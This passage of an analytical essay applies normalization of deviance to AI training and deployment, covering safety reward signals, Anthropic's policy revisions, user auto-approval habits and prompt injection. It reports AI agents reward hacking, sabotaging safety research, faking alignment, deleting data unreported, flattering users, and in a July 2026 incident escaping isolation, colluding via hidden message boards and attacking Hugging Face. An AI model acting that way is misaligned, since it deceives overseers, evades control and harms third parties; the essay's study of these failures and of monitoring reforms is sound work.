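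Some versions of the method leave out the division. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) omits it to avoid a bias related to prompt difficulty. Without the division, a large penalty also keeps its size.

Grading on a curve has another weakness, which is that a group of identical scores teaches the model nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculated how often this happens when the grader marks each response as safe or unsafe. If each response has a chance p of being safe, the chance that a group of G responses contains both kinds is:

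1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that a response is safe | Groups of eight with both safe and unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

Once a model almost always responds safely to a set of prompts, it gets hardly any safety signal from them. Chen and colleagues regard this as saturation, since the model has little left to learn on those prompts. By itself, the lack of signal stops the model from improving but doesn't make it less safe.

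Something else, such as a reward for finishing the task, would have to cause the drift. Eight safe responses can still differ in how well they do the job, so training would favour the one that did it best, even if that made the agent slightly less careful. But as the agent became less safe, more groups would contain both safe and unsafe responses, and the safety signal would return. When 99.9 percent of responses are safe, fewer than one group in 100 is mixed, while at 90 percent more than half are. The formula therefore suggests that the drift would slow down as long as training still included situations where the agent could be careless and the grader noticed. If developers dropped those situations from later training, or the harm was too rare to appear in them, training would not correct the drift.

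The signal also disappears when a model is almost always unsafe, which worried Chen and colleagues more. In their preliminary study, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups, so the model had no safe example to move toward. Training often also includes a small reward for variety, which, without a safety signal, spreads the model's answers over more kinds of unsafe response. In their analysis, if that reward and the pull toward the original model have equal weight, the probabilities of two unsafe responses would move from 80 and 20 percent to 67 and 33 percent.

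Training with ordinary GRPO reduced the average safety error of three of the four models tested. The exception was Qwen3-4B, whose rate of harmful responses on one test rose from 8 to 32 percent. These were chat models answering harmful requests, so the results do not show how an agent would behave over a long task.

### Whether caution survives later training

Developers usually train a model in stages, so later stages could weaken the caution it learned earlier. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models using 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asked to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

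Plaut trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected attempts, chosen first for safety and then for helpfulness alone. After the safety stage, Qwen 2.5 7B asked the user to confirm the dose. Plaut measured how much of this caution survived the helpfulness stage:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

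A value of 1 means the later training did no damage, and 0 means it erased the gains. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order, the later safety training erased almost all of the gains in helpfulness.

This is good evidence that caution is not always fragile, but it is a weak test of the shortcut mechanism. In Plaut's training examples, the more helpful attempts were almost as safe as the others, so the helpfulness stage gave little direct reward for carelessness. The models also learned from a fixed set of attempts, so they could not discover shortcuts of their own. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

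The experiment also had only one later training stage. If each of five later stages preserved 84 percent of the remaining gains, 42 percent would be left. The loss could instead level off after the first stage. Repeating the helpfulness training several times would show which happens.

Sabbaghi and colleagues found more erosion in chat models. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on general instructions or school mathematics. Models lost more of their safety the further their answers moved from those they gave before, although larger models lost less. Training on mathematics does not reward a model for answering harmful requests, so this looks like forgetting rather than learned risk-taking.

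The two studies are compatible because Plaut measured careful action on legitimate requests, while Sabbaghi and colleagues measured refusals. Neither study rewarded models for breaking the rules.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of training that rewards cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

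Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a code that means success. They then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the project 12 percent of the time. When the researchers asked about its goals, its reasoning in about half of its answers involved pretending to share their goals. Further safety training with ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave as an agent.

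The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This permission seems to have kept the cheating from spreading to other tasks, whereas NASA's "acceptable" label made it easier to accept further damage.

In this study, cheating reliably earned a reward, and the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. That differs from a gradual loss of caution when disasters are rare. But the study shows that rewarding a lapse in one kind of task can make a model behave worse in others, a danger the worked example leaves out.

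Less serious cheating may also spread. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on cheating that did little harm made it cheat more in cases where this was clearly undesirable, and the effect was larger than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the cheating did not have to spread very far. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic published another study in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

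### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Good scores can also mislead the people who decide whether to release a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users can give a thumbs-up immediately, but the harm from bad advice may come weeks later, and the developer may never learn of it. Training could therefore favour flattery even if it did more harm than good overall.

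The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have measured the problem. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar problem when they could not quantify their concern about cold seals.

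OpenAI said it would let problems of this kind block future releases, even without precise measurements. In this episode, good scores outweighed people's unease, but it is not a case of normalization, because OpenAI had not repeatedly accepted the same warning and it withdrew the update within days of seeing the problem.

### Whether newer models are worse

If each round of training wore down caution, newer models should cheat more than older ones from the same developer on the same test. The few comparisons available suggest that newer models cheat less.

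Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

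| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5. The Gemini 4 models all had cheating rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, much lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The Google comparison is less clear because Flash is a line of smaller, cheaper models. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

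An older set of models shows a similar pattern. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, Claude Sonnet 4.0 cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on fewer than 10 percent. Newer models may cheat less partly because they recognize that they are being tested.

These comparisons are evidence against a general decline, but they cannot rule out a decline in something nobody measures. Developers know about cheating and can train against it, but other kinds of carelessness might grow unnoticed. A few hundred test runs would also be unlikely to reveal a disaster that happens once in 10,000 uses. Gray Swan's test is more likely to detect a problem because it counts the shortcuts, which are much more common than disasters.

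The differences between developers are perhaps more informative than the changes over time. All the leading developers use reinforcement learning, yet their models' cheating rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, so the details of training seem to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and also found large differences between styles of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the shortcuts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them 13.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek trained that model with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good answers.

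A low score on one test does not guarantee good behaviour on another. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported the results of testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Making caution pay

Developers can change the worked example by penalizing near misses, which happen more often than disasters. Suppose one in five skipped checks leads to a near miss, such as an attempt to delete live data that another safeguard blocks. A penalty of 10 points for each near miss would fit under the cap and lower the agent's score by an average of 2 points per episode, as much as the rare disaster does. A batch of 1,000 episodes would contain about 200 near misses, so the penalty would affect training in every batch.

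The grader can also check each action without waiting for anything to go wrong. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's choice of tools, the details it enters into them, its final response and its helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty for that whole part of the score. Training on these scores cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while a simpler system of rules cut it to 24.2 percent. The model's score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5 percent.

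The results were weaker for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose risk score fell only from 37.1 to 28.2 percent. Two simpler reward schemes ruined that model's ability to use tools. Even detailed scoring can lead a model to new shortcuts. Loye and colleagues added a penalty for empty reasoning because a model might otherwise leave out its reasoning to satisfy the safety rules.

If a disaster comes without near misses, developers can simulate it more often than it would really happen. If it occurred in one of every 100 uses instead of one in 10,000, a penalty of 200 points would keep the average penalty per use the same, and almost every batch of 1,000 uses would contain several disasters. This works only if developers have thought of the disaster, the cap on penalties is above 100 points, and the simulation is convincing. Claude Mythos 5 mistook real systems for simulated ones, and an agent trained on simulated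 disasters might be careful only in settings that resemble its training.

Training can also give bad outcomes more weight than they have in a simple average. Sabbaghi and colleagues do this by maximizing:

−λ × ln(average of e^(−score ÷ λ))

A smaller λ puts more weight on the worst scores. Suppose a model scores 1 on 99 of 100 attempts and 0 on the other. Its ordinary average is 0.99, but with λ at 0.2, the value used in the main safety experiments, the formula gives about 0.82. A model that always scored 0.9 would rank higher. The method helped models keep refusing harmful requests after further training. It also helped preserve other skills. After training on code, a mathematics model's accuracy fell from 73 percent to 64.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent under ordinary GRPO. But the formula can only give weight to failures that appear in training, so it would not help in a batch without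 any.

A model that never produces a safe response needs an example of one. Chen and colleagues supplied written safe answers to harmful prompts and also changed the training in other ways. Qwen3-4B's average safety error, which includes needless refusals, fell from 22.6 to 1.7 percent.

Developers should also compare each new model with a fixed limit, because imprecise tests make a moving baseline harder to notice. With error ranges as wide as Gray Swan's, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor could dismiss five successive rises of 2 percentage points as noise, while the cheating rate went from 4 to 14 percent.

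Keeping a test fixed is difficult because its questions can leak into training data or become too easy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent leaks. When developers have to replace a test, they can run older models on the new version so that results remain comparable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment, meaning goals or habits that conflict with what their developers intended. One argument relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and another on direct testing of the models the report covers, in an alignment assessment. The argument from earlier models resembles NASA's argument from earlier flights. Anthropic acknowledges that this argument calls for caution because models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models become larger.

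## Whether the people who build and use AI are normalizing its failures

AI companies have deadlines, competitors and written safety rules, so Vaughan's idea fits them more naturally than it fits their agents. The companies share some of the conditions she blamed at NASA, but there is less evidence that they have come to accept known failures because nothing bad followed. Anthropic withdrew a central safety promise in 2026 mainly because of competition. OpenAI came closer to NASA's pattern with the shuttle that summer, when it continued and then restarted tests in which agents had already escaped their limits.

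### Security without an attacker

Many agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in a 2025 essay that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They know that a language model does not reliably follow instructions, especially when someone tries to mislead it, yet they let it take actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they relax their precautions. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quotes this argument and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes real economic harm.

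Shuttle managers made the same inference, but a good record is even weaker evidence of safety when the danger is an attacker. Unlike cold weather acting on a weak seal, an attacker looks for whatever works and can keep trying. An agent that has never faced an attacker will have a perfect record however weak its defences are. Even an agent that resists 99 percent of attempts has about a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in 500 independent attempts.

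Whether companies are normalizing this danger depends on what they required before. A company that made staff approve every payment, then dropped the rule after a year without incidents, would be a clear case. A company that replaced the approvals with a strict spending limit may have improved its security, and one that never required approval had no standard to relax. Rehberger's claim is about a trend, so testing it would take records of many companies' safeguards over several years.

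### Four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms in these disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate together in the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

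Production pressure is easy to document, since Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for changing its safety policy. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Their evidence is thin because three of the four works they cite date from 2014 to 2018, before the current race between chatbot makers, and cannot show how companies decide on releases today.

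The argument that companies are falsely assured is that they treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, so each release makes it harder to demand more evidence for the next. Anthropic's argument from its earlier models partly fits this pattern. But Anthropic (2026) did the opposite in February 2026, when it wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. Barkett and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but it fits poorly because the model that did most of the damage was still being tested and had never been released.

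The incident is much better evidence of structural secrecy. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July still did not know about the message board. Barkett and colleagues rely instead on the public departures of safety researchers from several companies. Those researchers had inside knowledge of their employers, but satisfied employees had less reason to leave or speak out.

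Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules. They compare this with the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. The comparison is fair, but "erosion" is the wrong word, because outside oversight of AI was never strong and has grown in some places. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

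The evidence is therefore good for production pressure and structural secrecy, and weakest for false assurance, which is the mechanism closest to normalization itself.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their argument. Like Vaughan, they started from accidents, so their cases cannot show how often the four mechanisms end in disaster. The full evidence for normalization appears only after a failure. Until then, resignations and policy revisions would also be expected from organizations learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are also harder to inspect than a burned seal, and it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly.

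Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI are much more aware of such dangers than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a similar stage. AI companies employ large safety teams, and some make discussing risk part of their public image. But they argue that awareness is not enough if the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

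A young industry may also have no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, since whatever companies do becomes the standard. They may be right, but that is a different problem from normalization of deviance. The companies' published safety policies are a better place to look for it, because they record what each company said it would do.

### Telling learning from normalization

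Barkett and colleagues propose using those policies to test whether a company is learning or normalizing risk. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is normalizing risk, they should follow competitive events and the wording should become more permissive over time. For example, raising the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards would look like learning just after a study showed that the old level was harmless, but like normalization just after a rival released a stronger model. Barkett and colleagues leave it to future researchers to apply the test across many companies and years.

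The test would have misclassified NASA's decision as learning, because when Thiokol and Marshall accepted O-ring erosion in 1984, they relied on laboratory results and were not reacting to a competitor. It could also misclassify a company's open response to a rival as normalization, even if nobody there had come to think of the danger as normal. Timing is useful evidence, but researchers also have to ask whether the new information was good enough to justify the change.

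### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by the end of May 2026. The policy concerns catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up.

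The table uses Anthropic's change log. The last column is a judgment about whether each revision made the policy stricter or looser.

| Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Maximum time between tests extended from 3 months to 6 | Looser on testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard | Looser |
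| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Definition of one threshold clarified | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that helps oversee the company may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons revised | Unclear |

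In the 2024 revision, Anthropic disclosed several cases where it had not fully followed its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and responded by doubling the interval between rounds, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That reason would have been valid before the deadline passed, but an extra two weeks would have been enough to cover a three-day delay.

In another lapse, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin its policy called for. The tests were supposed to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with room for a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company said that nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead, judged the risk minimal and amended the policy to acknowledge the problem.

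No rival appears in that account, so the change would count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test. The change also resembles the shuttle decisions, because Anthropic had missed a requirement, saw no harm and changed the requirement. The important difference is that Anthropic published the lapse, whereas Marshall's managers left the first O-ring damage out of their top-level review.

Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its security standard is hard to classify. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put safeguards of that level into effect and had to meet it. Anthropic's reason for the change can't be inferred from that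 timing.

Other changes look more like learning. By early 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy required only for models that had.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause remained in its policy until the February 2026 rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the later 2.x versions kept the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic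 wrote of the stricter, industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

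The first reason is new information about safety, which suggests that Anthropic was learning. The others concern politics and competitors, and they mattered more to the decision, because ambiguous thresholds are a reason for better tests or more caution rather than for dropping a promise to pause. This part of the rewrite therefore counts as normalization on Barkett and colleagues' test. But it is better described as a deliberate retreat under competitive pressure, because Anthropic said that the danger was real and that pausing alone might make it worse. It did not argue that past releases had gone well and the promise was unnecessary.

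Critics think the retreat broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite within Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled conversations in which Anthropic's employees never said that the commitment depended on what other companies did.

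The new policy has some features of a good waiver. Anthropic still publishes the stricter measures, and its risk reports must address the gaps between those measures and its own. Anthropic also rejected defining future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have moved the baseline in a way few outsiders could detect. But the policy lacks the consent that NASA's current rule requires, because Anthropic is accepting a risk on behalf of people it has not asked.

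### What users approve

Users could normalize risk more simply, by approving an agent's actions so often that they stop checking them. Anthropic measured part of this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks for permission before each action by default but lets users turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits differ with experience.

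| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

In the approval figures, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. The 5 percent figure for interruptions comes from users with about 10 sessions.

Automatic approval may have risen because uneventful sessions made people less careful, but there are other possible explanations. The default setting is inconvenient, and some people may have taken time to change it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning, since those who distrusted it had less reason to keep using it. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by following the same users and comparing those who had a near miss with those who did not.

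Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how experienced users supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching it and stepping in when needed. The higher interruption rate supports this, but the rate may also rise because automatic approval lets each turn run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. An interruption can also come too late to save a file that the user could have kept by refusing permission to delete it.

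Outside Claude Code, Anthropic analysed almost a million actions taken by agents that customers built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes can be harder to spot. Most actions carried little risk, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see any checks that customers made elsewhere.

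These studies measure how much freedom people give agents, not whether they would notice a dangerous request. Anthropic reports that people now spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code, long enough for approval to become a habit. Lee and colleagues found that agents broke fewer rules when a scripted user kept questioning them, but a real user might get tired or begin to trust the agent. An experiment could insert one clearly unsafe request among many harmless ones, early for some users and late for others. If the users who saw it late approved it more often, that would be good evidence that their caution had faded.

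### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR.

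Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and their main goal was to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. Some agents refused to take part. One agent stopped after recognizing that it should not harm real systems, then continued when another told it to go ahead.

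OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warning signs over the two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents began leaving notes for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
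| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known routes and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents found new routes, set up another message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack the next day |

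The June decision resembles the shuttle reviews most closely. Staff knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, but no outside harm was visible, and the test continued. OpenAI's July response also resembles how NASA treated foam damage as a repair job. OpenAI fixed the routes the agents had used, but gave them similar tasks again without establishing why they were trying to escape.

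Even so, the evidence is not enough to show normalization. OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff allowed the test to continue, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone cited that decision as a precedent in July. The leaders who responded to the outage did not know about the message board, so they could not have regarded it as normal. OpenAI also learned only afterwards that a related kind of cheating had increased during training and that training had rewarded it. Poor communication explains more of this than a gradual relaxation of standards does, though standards might have slipped after a few more harmless outages.

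OpenAI treated the attack as an anomaly that required new rules. The company called it a "warning shot", paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

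The most important change is in the burden of proof. In June, staff could let a test continue without showing that it was safe. Under the new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar reversal for releases, with developers needing positive evidence of safety before each new stage.

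These reforms followed serious harm to another company, so they do not show that OpenAI would have changed its rules after a harmless warning. OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" in its technical report, caused by a rare combination of events. That description could make a later, less dramatic escape easier to dismiss, although the company warned that future incidents may look different.

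Outsiders know little about how staff handled the early warnings beyond what OpenAI has disclosed. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13, and did not investigate the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's reforms. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

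Barkett and colleagues want a body for AI like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the airlines and the FAA and publishes its findings in full. Such a body could check how often severe alerts at OpenAI lead to a pause, including alerts that turn out to be harmless, and whether the 30-minute limit stays the same after a long run of false alarms.
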